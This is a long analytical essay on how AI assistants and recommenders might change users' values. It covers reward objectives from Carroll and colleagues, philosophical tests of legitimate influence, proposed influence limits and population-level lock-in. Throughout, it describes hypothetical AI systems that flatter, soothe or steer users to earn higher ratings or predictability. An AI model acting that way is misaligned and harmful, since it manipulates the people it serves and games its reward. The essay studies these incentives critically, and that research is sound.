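| Sparse autoencoder features | Habits that the auditor hadn't thought of | Behaviour that the test conversations don't trigger |
| Steering directions | Whether an internal pattern changes the model's replies | Whether the replies change the user |
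| Measuring people over time | Whether values moved, compared with a similar group | Harm to a small group, and changes that reach both groups |

Interpretability could be most useful for deciding whom to survey. If a chatbot's activations show that it distinguishes users who depend on it from those who don't, and its advice differs between them, researchers can follow the dependent users specifically. They can also check for this distinction and the difference in advice before release, whereas a year-long study of users can detect a change in values only after it has happened.

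## Whose preferences should count when preferences change?

A long study of chatbot users could show that their values had changed, but not that the change was bad, because that depends on whose standards apply. Carroll and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of Alice. She has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

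Whatever the assistant does, it goes against something Alice asked for. The case is harder if the assistant helped to change her mind. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. It ignores her first request and supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied. She now endorses what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her when she made that first request.

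### Who could judge the change to be bad

An outsider who calls the change bad might be judging it by the earlier Alice's standards. One reason to favour those standards is that she made her request before the assistant could influence her. But people also outgrow their earlier views. If her worry about food had been turning into an obsession, a good therapist might also have tried to soothe it.

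The later Alice knows what both ways of living are like, but her approval is weak evidence because the assistant learned to produce it. Later approval can mislead even without manipulation. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) shows this with a case based on the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's work. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, and if she waits three months there is no risk. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but this is a bad reason not to wait.

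Other people could judge instead. Alice's doctor may know facts that she gets wrong, but may also care more about a long life than she does, and overriding her for that reason would be paternalistic. Some philosophers have therefore imagined an ideal judge who is calm, impartial and fully informed. Roderick Firth required this judge to be omniscient. Nobody can consult such a judge, and a system that tries to predict its verdict faces the difficulties described earlier for extrapolated wishes.

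### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give a system, each of which determines whose ratings count. In the table, a "possible self" is any cognitive state that the system could bring about, including by doing nothing.

| Objective | What the system aims for | Reason for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The highest total when people rate each step as they are at the time | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards changing people into more generous raters |
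| Final reward | The highest total when people as they are at the end rate every step | Judgement tends to improve with hindsight | Ignores any objection that people held before they changed |
| Initial reward | The highest total when people as they are at the start rate every step | Changing people can't change the standard | Can cause lock-in, and can still change people for the worse |
| Natural shifts reward | The highest total by the preferences people would have had at each step without the system | People can still develop in their own way | Gives up on helping people do better than they would alone, and can still change them |
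| Constrained real-time reward | The highest real-time reward that leaves people's preferences to develop as they would without the system | Rules out influence | Rules out welcome influence too, and often leaves little to do |
| Myopic reward | The highest rating for the next step from people as they are now | A system that ignores the future has no reason to shape it | Some influence pays off at once, and the system is less capable |
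| Privileged reward | The highest total by one chosen standard | If one standard is correct, the system should use it | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | A policy that no possible self rates below doing nothing, and that no other such policy beats for one self without being worse for another | No self is worse off by its own standard | Often permits only inaction |

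Maximising final reward leaves a system freest to change people's preferences. Under real-time reward, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist became worthwhile only after three steps. Under final reward, one step is enough, because the converted Bob rates his conversion at 100, while an unconverted Bob would rate being left alone at 10. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles final reward, since raters judge answers after reading them and may already have been persuaded by them. They also liken it to myopic reward. Which comparison fits depends on details such as what counts as a single step.

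Under natural shifts reward, the assistant can help Alice order fast food if she would have given up her diet without the assistant. If she gave it up only because the assistant soothed her, her new preference doesn't count. But drifting back to fast food may be both what she would have done on her own and what she asked the assistant to prevent, in which case the objective would lead the assistant to help her do it.

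Her first request was a meta-preference, a preference about how to treat her own later preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their formalism can represent meta-preferences only indirectly, because a person's reward function assigns values to what the system does but can't directly assign a value to a change from one reward function to another.

### The reluctant poet

Initial reward may appeal to anyone worried about manipulation, because a system can't raise its score by changing the person's preferences, but it can favour an outcome the person would hate. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to become one, and he would then hate it.

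In the paper, Derek the poet rates each step of his new life at −10. The other numbers here are made up. Suppose that ambitious Derek would give 10 to every step spent on poetry, and that any step without poetry gets 0. Over ten steps, the totals are:

| Objective | Assistant encourages poetry throughout | Assistant leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 10 × 10 = 100 | 0 |
| Real-time reward | 10 + 9 × (−10) = −80 | 0 |

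An assistant that maximises initial reward will turn Derek into a poet and keep him at it however unhappy he becomes. Living the life he originally wanted changes his preferences so that he no longer wants it, though the change itself earns the assistant no reward. Maximising natural shifts reward has the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone.

Carroll and colleagues count this as a failure but accept that readers may disagree. They adapted the case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and it raises the question of whether a desire should still count after the person has lost it. Many writers have been miserable while writing and would defend their choice to do it. The Derek in the example is worse off than they are, because after the first step nobody, including him, wants the poems any more.

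If past desires keep their authority, Alice's assistant should go on refusing her, because she meant her request to hold even after she stopped wanting it to. But she might then be bound for decades by a request based on worries she no longer has. The case for refusing Alice is still stronger than the case for pushing Derek, because the later Alice also benefits from good health, whatever she now prefers to eat.

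### Lock-in

Initial reward can also stop people from changing when they should. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy by this measure is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he somehow returns to his natural outlook, the system will ignore his new objections and convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, a term they borrowed from discussions of whole societies and apply to one person's interactions with one system.

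They give the more realistic example of a therapy chatbot whose developers train it on one man's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may go on encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Collecting his preferences again every few months might not help, because by then he may repeat the ones the chatbot has reinforced.

An AI system can lock in a person's preferences without persuasion, by limiting what the person does. The paper describes a video game in which a person and a robot cook soup together. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and doing either job makes the player like it more. The player starts out enjoying only the plates. A robot that maximises initial reward has reason to block him from putting an onion in a pot, even when the onion would raise the team's score, because he might come to like handling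 onions. A robot that maximises real-time reward has the opposite incentive, and could keep him away from the plates until he gives in and handles onions, since each soup offers three chances to enjoy an onion and only one to enjoy a plate.

### Requiring every self to agree

ParetoUD avoids choosing between selves by giving each of them a veto. Its main condition is unambiguous desirability, the "UD" in the name. Let EU_θ(π) be the total reward that policy π is expected to earn when a person in cognitive state θ rates every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

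EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. If several policies meet the condition, the system has to pick one that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other acceptable policy would be better for one self and at least as good for all the rest.

ParetoUD sometimes allows an AI system to help someone by influencing their preferences. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but every possible version of Taylor thinks staying undecided is the worst outcome. The system may therefore encourage either career, though ParetoUD doesn't determine which.

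With Bob, only inaction passes, because his natural self objects to any conspiracy material. The same may be true for Alice. The earlier Alice vetoes soothing, and the Alice whom soothing would create vetoes refusing her fast food. This second veto is odd because that Alice may never exist, and her preferences count only because the assistant could produce her. A more persuasive assistant could produce more versions of Alice, each with a veto, so it might be allowed to do less for her. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

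ParetoUD can also be too permissive. In another of the paper's examples, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. He rates his situation at −1. A system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. ParetoUD selects this policy because the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every possible self's standard. But the man, now anxious and short of his new target, rates his situation at −5. ParetoUD does not count this change from fairly contented to anxious, because it compares the two outcomes by one self's standard at a time.

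### "As judged by themselves"

Economists and lawyers faced a similar problem when they asked whether governments may "nudge" people, for instance by listing the healthy dishes first on a cafeteria menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) treats self-control problems as one of the main kinds of case, and Alice seems to have one when she makes her first request.

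On Pettigrew's reading, a nudge passes the test if the person would be glad of it afterwards if they had all the evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought. This is more demanding than asking Alice whether she is happy. If the assistant soothed her by playing down the risks, the imagined Alice would know the real ones and might wish it had told her. But if she understands the risks and no longer minds them, the nudge passes, because the test corrects for false beliefs but not for changed values.

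*As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) argues that the test gives no single answer when a choice transforms the person who makes it, because people might be happy either way. Alice might come to love her healthy life and be grateful that her assistant kept refusing her, but if it had soothed her instead, she would already be grateful. Paul and Sunstein suggest that asking which life contains more welfare might settle such cases, despite serious doubts about whether anyone can compare such different lives. That comparison would probably favour good health for Alice, but the original test was appealing because it left this judgement to her.

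### Choosing to find out

L. A. Paul, the philosopher who wrote that paper with Sunstein, is best known for her work on transformative experiences, which teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and change their core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time. People deciding whether to have such an experience can't simply work out which option they would prefer, because they don't yet know what it is like and their preferences will be different afterwards.

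According to Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul answers that living authentically partly means discovering how one's preferences evolve, and that even a choice that brings hardship reveals something. On this view, Alice should decide whether she wants to find out what it is like to stop worrying about food, rather than try to predict which life will satisfy her more.

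This is better advice for Alice than for her assistant. If the decision to find out has to be hers, the assistant shouldn't soothe her without asking, but it can't use the view to decide which of her two requests to obey. Fast food is also probably not a transformative experience for someone who has eaten it before. Alice's values could change through months of small reassurances, without any single moment when she makes a choice.

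### Weighing past, present and future selves

One way to repair Thaler and Sunstein's test is to ask the person both before and after the nudge. That protects someone who doesn't want children from a government that nudges them into adopting, even if they would love being a parent. Pettigrew shows that this isn't enough. Someone might slightly prefer becoming a parent to staying child-free, and still prefer it afterwards, but find life as a parent far less rewarding than either life looks now. They would approve of the nudge both times, yet be better off without it. The anxious water drinker is in the same position.

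In a book on choices that can change what someone values, such as whether to adopt a child, Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of selves with different values. The present self chooses on behalf of all of them. It should give each self's values some weight, add up the weighted values for each possible life, and choose the life with the highest total. On this view, a nudge is legitimate if it leads to the life with the higher total by the person's own calculation, both before and after the nudge.

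His numbers for two potential parents show how this works. The present self gets three times the weight of the future self.

| Case | Value of parenthood to present self | Value of parenthood to future parent | Weighted value of parenthood | Weighted value of staying child-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | 8 | 128 | ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 | 12 |
| Unhappy parent | 128 | 12 | ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 | 120 |

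Pettigrew wanted the second result. The first is more surprising, because he says at the start of his paper that nudging the future happy parent into adopting seems illegitimate, but his own test allows it with these weights.

For Alice, the answer depends on how pleased the later Alice would be. Suppose both Alices give 12 to a life in which the assistant keeps her to her diet. The earlier Alice gives 2 to a life in which it soothes her, and the soothed Alice gives that life 30. With Pettigrew's weights, soothing scores ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 30 = 9, which is less than 12, so the assistant should keep her to the diet. But if the soothed Alice gave her life 50, soothing would score 14 and the assistant should soothe her. She would also approve afterwards, so the nudge would pass both before and after the change.

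This weakness is serious in a rule for AI systems, but less so in advice for people. Someone deciding whether to adopt has little control over what their future self will be like. An assistant that talks to Alice every day can shape her future self, and under this rule it would have reason to make that self as easy to delight as possible. The weight on Alice's present self makes this incentive weaker than the one real-time reward created with Bob, but doesn't remove it.

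Pettigrew thinks that people can justify giving less weight to future selves in whom they don't recognise themselves, and may give none to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. But many people have never decided how much their future selves should count. In that case, he says, a government shouldn't nudge them without strong evidence of how they would decide if they considered it. His reason is that such nudges would let an actor with great power over people's lives shape what those people want. That concern extends to a company whose assistant advises millions of people about what to eat.

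Alice could try to close the loophole by giving no weight to any self that an assistant had manipulated her into becoming. To do that, she would need to tell manipulation from honest persuasion, which requires looking at how the change happened as well as who approves of the result.

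## Which ways of changing someone's values are legitimate?

Education, therapy, religious conversion and addiction can all leave people content with their new values. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a willing addict, who is so pleased with his craving for a drug that he would try to restore it if it faded. A student who has come to love poetry might feel the same way about that love. If endorsing the new values were enough to make a change legitimate, the addict's change would be as legitimate as the student's.

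The pattern of a person's approval doesn't determine whether a change in their values is legitimate either. In the model by Carroll and colleagues, the ratings are identical for Bob, who became a conspiracy theorist, and Diana, whom an AI trainer nudged to exercise. Anyone who judges the two cases differently is relying on something the model leaves out. Some of the difference may be that exercise is good for people and conspiracy theories are not. But how a change came about also matters, which is easiest to see when the new value is harmless.

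### Taking part in the change

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, gives three examples of people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely until he begins to appreciate the music. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed.

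Loving jazz harms nobody, so any objection to Elsa's case must be about how she came to love it. Ammann calls a value change illegitimate when the problem is how it happened. She borrows the term from political philosophy, where legitimacy depends on procedures. She judges a change by how far the person determines it and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped at any time. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first meetings, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to choose. Finley's case is mixed. Nobody coerced them, but they did little except watch, and the platform was pursuing profit.

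A system can also wrong people by keeping their values from changing. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. A recommender that detected Daniel's boredom and never offered him jazz again might prevent a legitimate change.

Ammann is more critical of recommender systems in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*. She argues that when a platform steers what a population wants, people have no meaningful part in the change, and the platform's choice of what to show them makes the change harder to correct. She also expects such steering to simplify people's values, because simple wants are easier to predict. An AI assistant might improve its performance scores by narrowing someone's tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries. Another researcher replied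 that a system could gain by making people less predictable if it also made them easier to please. The objection to steering applies whoever is right, because people could also lose control of a change that made their tastes more varied.

Someone might have good reason to want a change in their values even though they couldn't correct its course. One reader compared such a change to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann accepts that her criterion would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, but she thinks abandoning it would risk much worse outcomes.

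Another reader raised the case of someone offered $1 million to take a pill that makes them 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes the next one more acceptable, so a person could choose freely every time and still become someone they would once have dreaded being. This seems the more serious problem for judging chatbots, because people also choose freely each time they open one. Ammann offers her criterion as a starting point and doesn't claim that self-determination covers everything.

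### Acquiring a value one does not yet have

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) explains why it is hard to see how people could bring about a change in their own values. If a new value follows from the values a person already has, they are only working out what they already cared about. If it doesn't, the change seems to be something that happens to them.

Callard (2017) answers that people can work towards a value they only dimly grasp, which she calls aspiration. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, she contrasts two changes in her own life. She gave up vegetarianism because her relatives in Hungary kept serving her meat and she already valued being a good guest. She calls this self-cultivation because she knew in advance what the change was for. When she began a doctorate in classics, she had only a vague sense that a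 classicist's life was worth having, and she worked through thousands of pages of translation to find out why. This was aspiration, like Daniel's weeks of listening to jazz.

Callard uses this distinction to argue that college students are aspirants, who need help but have to do the valuing themselves. She criticises two other views of college teaching. On the parental model, teachers know what is good for students, and the students needn't understand it. She thinks this suits small children but is insulting to adults. On the consumer model, students know what they want and pay for it. She objects that students go to college partly to learn what is worth wanting.

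Developers face a similar choice between a chatbot that decides what is good for the novelist and one that gives her whatever she already wants. Neither would help her become a better judge of writing. Callard also notes that aspirants are vulnerable to other people's assessments, because they can't yet tell how well they are doing. Someone still learning what makes dialogue good can't reliably tell whether praise is deserved. Flattery could therefore stop her from acquiring a value, as well as weaken one she already has.

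### Preferences about how preferences change

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation. They argue that people's own wishes about their preferences should help determine which changes are permissible. People have meta-preferences, such as the wish to enjoy exercise, and also preference-change preferences, which are about how their preferences should be formed. Someone who wants to enjoy exercise may be happy to learn to do so by joining a friend's running club but not through subliminal messages.

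Franklin and colleagues think people have good reason to want methods of change that are not manipulative, serve their interests and help them pursue their own goals. They add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. They also point out that the usual picture of ideal reflection as calm and fully informed depends on a meta-preference, since some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional.

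Ashton and Franklin (2022) apply these ideas in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They criticise methods that penalise a recommender for shifting users' preferences away from how they would have developed without it, because some users welcome the change. One of them, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recommender that preserved his dislike would leave him stuck with a preference he doesn't want.

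They suggest that a recommender should predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users the preferences it had inferred from their behaviour, so that they could disown any of them.

Consent of this kind would work better for a single film than for a long relationship. No single reply changed the novelist. If the chatbot had warned her before each reply that it might make her very slightly fonder of praise, she would soon have stopped reading the warnings. She could instead have consented once to the whole relationship, but nobody could have told her with much confidence how a year of it would change her.

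### Preferences with a suspect history

A system can change what people want by reducing their options, without persuading them of anything. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He called this an adaptive preference, which shifts to fit what is available without the person intending it, and contrasted it with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have. A man who talks mostly to a companion app and has lost touch with his friends may decide that he never cared much for company, even if the app never criticised his friends.

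Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's related argument that covert influence undermines autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. This argument explains what is wrong with subliminal advertising, but it seems too strict as a general test. Few people can say why they like their favourite music, and nobody chose the values they learned as small children.

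John Christman, another philosopher, proposed a more forgiving test in the 1990s. A desire is a person's own if they didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted had they paid attention to it. Their reflection on the process must also be free from self-deception and impairment. To apply this test to the novelist, someone could show her a year of transcripts in which the praise grew as the criticism disappeared, and ask whether she minds having come to love praise that way. This is more useful than asking whether she likes the chatbot, because she may love the praise and still object to how she came to love it. But if a year of flattery has made her worse at weighing criticism, her not minding is weak evidence that the desire is her own, and someone has to decide how much impairment would make her answer unreliable.

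### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Rational persuasion offers people reasons they can weigh for themselves. Coercion leaves them able to think clearly but removes every acceptable alternative. Philosophers generally treat manipulation as different from both but disagree about what distinguishes it.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. On this definition, influence that people fully understand isn't manipulation. Susser et al. consider the damage to autonomy a deeper harm than any financial loss.

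Ashton and Franklin disagree that manipulation has to be hidden, siding with *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, by the philosophers Benn and Lazar. A simulation by Chandra and colleagues supports this view. Knowing that a chatbot might be a flatterer only partly protected simulated users from false beliefs, so disclosure may help but doesn't make influence harmless.

Klenk also rejects the hidden-influence view and argues that manipulation is careless influence. Roughly, a manipulator uses whatever works without caring whether it helps the other person see good reasons. This account fits training on approval well, because such training reinforces whatever earns high ratings. A chatbot could be manipulative in this sense without having a hidden plan.

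Benn and Lazar argue that the main problem with automated influence is a crisis of legitimacy, rather than anything in individual interactions. They also think that objections based on privacy, exploitation and manipulation are stronger when they concern the structure of automated influence. A feed that nudges one viewer towards jazz does little harm, but a company that can nudge tens of millions of people has a power over them that they never granted it. That power would be worrying even if every nudge were acceptable.

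### Seven tests applied to four cases

These accounts suggest seven questions to ask about a change in someone's values:

- **Awareness:** does the person know what is influencing them, and roughly how?
- **Accurate information:** does the influence rely on true claims, fairly selected?
- **Endorsement on reflection:** would the person approve of the process if they understood it?
- **Reversibility:** could they return to their old values if they wanted to?
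- **Ability to leave:** could they stop partway without paying a high price?
- **Interest:** whom does the influence mainly serve?
- **Speed:** is the change slow enough for the person to notice it and reconsider?

The good teacher in the table below is Callard's best teacher, who used to answer a student's remark by asking for another sentence. The sweetened feed is the one that led the retired teacher to watch more and angrier political videos. The flattering companion is the novelist's chatbot. In the last case, a man enters a residential programme to stop drinking and agrees that staff will keep his phone and money for 30 days, even if he asks for them back.

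| Test | Good teacher | Sweetened feed | Flattering companion | Recovery programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Partly: the student wants to learn but can't foresee what she will value | Little: she knows that an algorithm picks the videos, but not how it affects her | Little: she may suspect flattery but miss its effects | Yes |
| Accurate information | Yes | Doubtful: each video may be true, but the selection is lopsided | No | Yes, if staff are frank about relapse |
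| Endorsement on reflection | Very likely | Doubtful | Doubtful, though she likes the result | Yes at the start, perhaps not on day ten |
| Reversibility | Low | Uncertain | Uncertain, and lower once she loses her other critics | High, since relapse is common |
| Ability to leave | Yes, by dropping the course | Yes, but habit makes it hard | Yes, but attachment makes it hard | Limited for 30 days |
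| Interest | The student | Mainly the platform | Partly the user, partly the developer | The patient |
| Speed | Slow | Slow | Slow | Fast |

### Where the tests conflict

Judging changes by whether they can be reversed would count against good teaching, because someone who has learned to read poetry well can't easily unlearn it, and a teacher isn't better if the lessons wear off. Elster treated permanence as a sign of learning, because adaptive preferences, which people form to fit the options they have, tend to change back when the options do. But an addiction can also be hard to reverse, so permanence alone doesn't show whether a change is legitimate.

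The speed test has similar problems. Many of the best-known religious conversions were sudden, and a bereavement can change overnight what someone cares about. Slow change gives people a chance to reconsider only if they notice it. The feed and the chatbot pass the speed test partly because they change people in steps too small to notice.

In the recovery programme, endorsement conflicts with the ability to leave. On day ten the man demands his phone to arrange a drink. If the staff return it, they go against what he asked for when he signed the agreement, and if they refuse, they hold him to a process he now wants to stop. Alice's assistant faced the same choice over fast food. The programme has a better case for refusing, because its restriction ends after 30 days, whereas her request could have bound her for decades.

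Requiring people to be fully aware of how their values will change conflicts with aspiration, in which someone tries to acquire a value they don't yet hold. A student who wants to learn to love poetry can't give fully informed consent, because she would have to love it already to know what she was agreeing to. It seems enough that she knows what kind of process she has joined and can question the teacher as she goes.

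Counting how many tests each case passes would therefore be a poor way to judge legitimacy. The feed does better than the recovery programme on speed and on the ability to leave, yet few people would think it more legitimate. Accurate information and serving the person's interests are the best tests for separating good cases from bad, but passing both isn't enough. A companion chatbot could secretly train lonely users to be more sociable, using only true statements and purely for their benefit, and many would still resent it when they found out. Reversibility and slowness are most useful as precautions when nobody knows whether a change is good, because they make mistakes easier to correct.

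### Numerical limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* tries to turn several of these ideas into limits that a system must obey while it pursues an estimate of the user's wellbeing. The main one, called bounded influence, compares a person's preferences under the system's policy π with those they would have under a baseline policy π₀. If θₜ stands for the person's preferences at time *t*, the gap between the two is

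Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

where E is the expected value and d is some measure of distance. The system has to satisfy two conditions:

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, adding up the gaps at every time step

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max, at every time step

B is a budget for the total influence, and the paper intends δ_max to limit how fast people change.

The second condition has a flaw. Suppose a student's love of poetry would stay at 20 out of 100 without teaching. One influence raises it steadily to 40 over five weeks, while another has no effect for four weeks and then raises it to 40 all at once.

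| Gap from baseline | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 60 |
| Sudden change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If B is 50 and δ_max is 20, the sudden change satisfies both conditions and the gradual one exceeds the budget. The formula measures the student's distance from the baseline each week, but a speed limit would have to measure how much that distance grew since the week before. Measuring that growth would be an easy fix, since the gradual change never adds more than 4 points in a week and the sudden one adds 20.

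The budget also penalises changes that last. If the student's love of poetry stays at 40, she uses another 20 points every week, so any lasting change will eventually exceed any fixed budget. Because the formula averages over possible futures before it measures distance, it can also miss large effects. A companion equally likely to make a man 30 points more trusting or 30 points less would have an expected effect of zero.

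The choice of baseline matters even more. Suppose the man's craving for alcohol would stay at 80 out of 100 without help, and the recovery programme lowers it to 30. Compared with no intervention, the programme has a gap of 50, while an app that leaves his craving at 80 has a gap of 0. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for problems such as addiction, and suggests a human tutor as a possible baseline in education. If the drinker's baseline were a human counsellor who would lower his craving to 35, the programme's gap would shrink to 5.

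But anyone who picks the counsellor as the baseline has already decided that reducing the craving is legitimate. A developer could equally pick the average commercial chatbot as the baseline for an AI companion, and the companion would then not be penalised for any flattery that had become normal in the industry.

The paper proposes four other constraints:

- **Epistemic integrity** requires that factual errors which feed into people's preferences do not grow on average. It doesn't cover moral disagreements.
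- **Empowerment under uncertainty** asks a system to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want.
- **Reflective endorsement** limits how much people may regret what happened, judged by their preferences at the end.
- **Inner coherence** limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as any standard based on later approval, because a system can meet it by changing a person so that they have no regrets. Requiring inner coherence could rule out aspiration, since Callard says that an aspirant's new values may well clash with her old ones. A student who is learning to hear hard criticism will probably feel that conflict for years, whereas flattery would spare her from it. None of the constraints requires that people know they are being influenced.

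*Constructive Alignment* presents this as a sketch and leaves others to decide how to measure distance, how large the limits should be and which baseline to use. Its formulas are useful mainly because they show that these choices have to be made.

### When the system changes the standard

Ashton and Franklin raise an objection to their own proposal. A recommender that must respect people's meta-preferences could change those first, then change their ordinary preferences with their approval. Suppose the retired teacher enjoys angry political videos but wishes she didn't. The feed could show her persuasive speakers who argue that anger is a civic duty. Once she agreed, the same videos would satisfy her meta-preferences too.

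Asking what she prefers about her meta-preferences doesn't solve the problem, because the feed can influence those preferences too. Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, which offers some protection, but they leave open how easily a recommender could change them. Recording her meta-preferences before she first uses the feed would protect them but risk lock-in.

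The objection most weakens the test of endorsement on reflection, because that test relies on the person's own judgement. Other tests rely on that judgement less. An auditor can check whether the videos made false claims, how hard it is to leave the platform, and whether the feed chose those speakers because they kept people watching. The answers would not depend on what the teacher now thinks of her anger.

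Such an audit could show that the platform had wronged her, but not that her new value was mistaken. Elsa might leave the cult in disgust after learning exactly how it made her love jazz, but still go on listening to jazz, because what she learned gave her no reason to stop.

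## How could a whole society tell moral progress from harmful drift?

Elsa's friends could see that the cult had changed her, because they had known her before and hadn't joined it. If everyone had joined, nobody would still judge music as Elsa once did. A few AI systems with hundreds of millions of users could put a whole society in that position. Researchers would have no unaffected group to compare with the users, and the people who might warn about the change would be using the same systems. Old surveys and novels would still show that values had changed, but not what had changed them or whether the change was for the better.

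### Predicting people by changing them

As Krueger and colleagues pointed out, a company's recommender can predict people better by learning about them or by changing them. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of research on predictions that affect what they predict, calls these learning and steering. Suppose 60% of a feed's users prefer cookery videos and 40% prefer gardening, but the company can't tell which users are which. If it guesses "cookery" for everyone, it is right 60% of the time. It could improve by learning more about each user, or by showing everyone cookery videos until 90% of them prefer cookery, so that the same guess is right 90% of the time.

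*Performative Power*, by Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, proposes a way to measure performative power, which is a firm's ability to cause change in the population that uses its algorithm. According to their summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, this power grows with the firm's market position and user base, and shrinks when users can switch to a close substitute. For example, a small feed that kept showing cookery to gardeners would lose them to a rival, but a feed with no rivals could keep them until their tastes changed.

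Ammann uses the idea of performative power to explain how illegitimate value change could spread through a population. A firm with little of this power has to take people's behaviour as given and learn to predict it from past data, while a firm with a lot can, in effect, choose how people will behave and then predict the behaviour it brings about. Because firms profit from predictable users, for instance through advertising, she expects this steering to simplify people's values. She thinks it will also make their values more alike, and cites studies of popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to concentrate on items that are already popular.

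A researcher who replied to Ammann thought that popularity bias was probably an accidental side effect, much as television changed how people get information without anyone planning it. He added that even a wholly benevolent firm would face the problem, because nobody can specify exactly which changes of value are legitimate. Ammann answered that even if no single system gains by steering people, an economy that relies heavily on AI might, as a whole, reward steering. That is plausible but harder to test, because there is no longer one algorithm to examine.

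An auditor also cannot treat a firm's accurate predictions as evidence that the firm has not changed people. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that it is always possible to predict social events accurately, however much the predictions influence the outcome.

### A loop between users and a chatbot

Feeds mostly adapt to each user separately, whereas developers usually train a chatbot on the preferences of all its users together. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this shared training could entrench a whole population's beliefs, because the model learns what people believe, repeats it to them, and then learns it again from people who now believe it more firmly.

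In one mathematical model, a group of people and one chatbot try to estimate an unknown number. Each of them takes noisy measurements. The people tell the chatbot their estimates and how confident they are, and the chatbot combines these reports and announces the result. Each person treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own report. They therefore count their own evidence twice, become more confident, and report that increased confidence back to the chatbot.

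Let *N* be the number of participants including the chatbot, λ₁ the weight that the chatbot gives to each person's report, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the chatbot. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's report as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the true number if

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

To see why, suppose that everyone becomes one unit more confident. The chatbot gains λ₁ units from each of the *N* − 1 people and passes on a fraction λ₂ of the total, so each person gets back (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, each person gets back exactly one unit. With both weights at 0.2, each gets back four units, and 4⁵ = 1,024 after five round trips. New measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so they can never outweigh the errors in the early ones. Below the threshold, each round trip returns less confidence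 than the last, so the new measurements eventually outweigh those errors.

Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each report less as the group grows, so the condition may be harder to meet with millions of users than it looks. The model also leaves out conversation between people and assumes that there is a true number to find. It can explain how people become more confident than their evidence justifies, but it isn't clear what a false answer would be to a question such as how much a writer should care about criticism.

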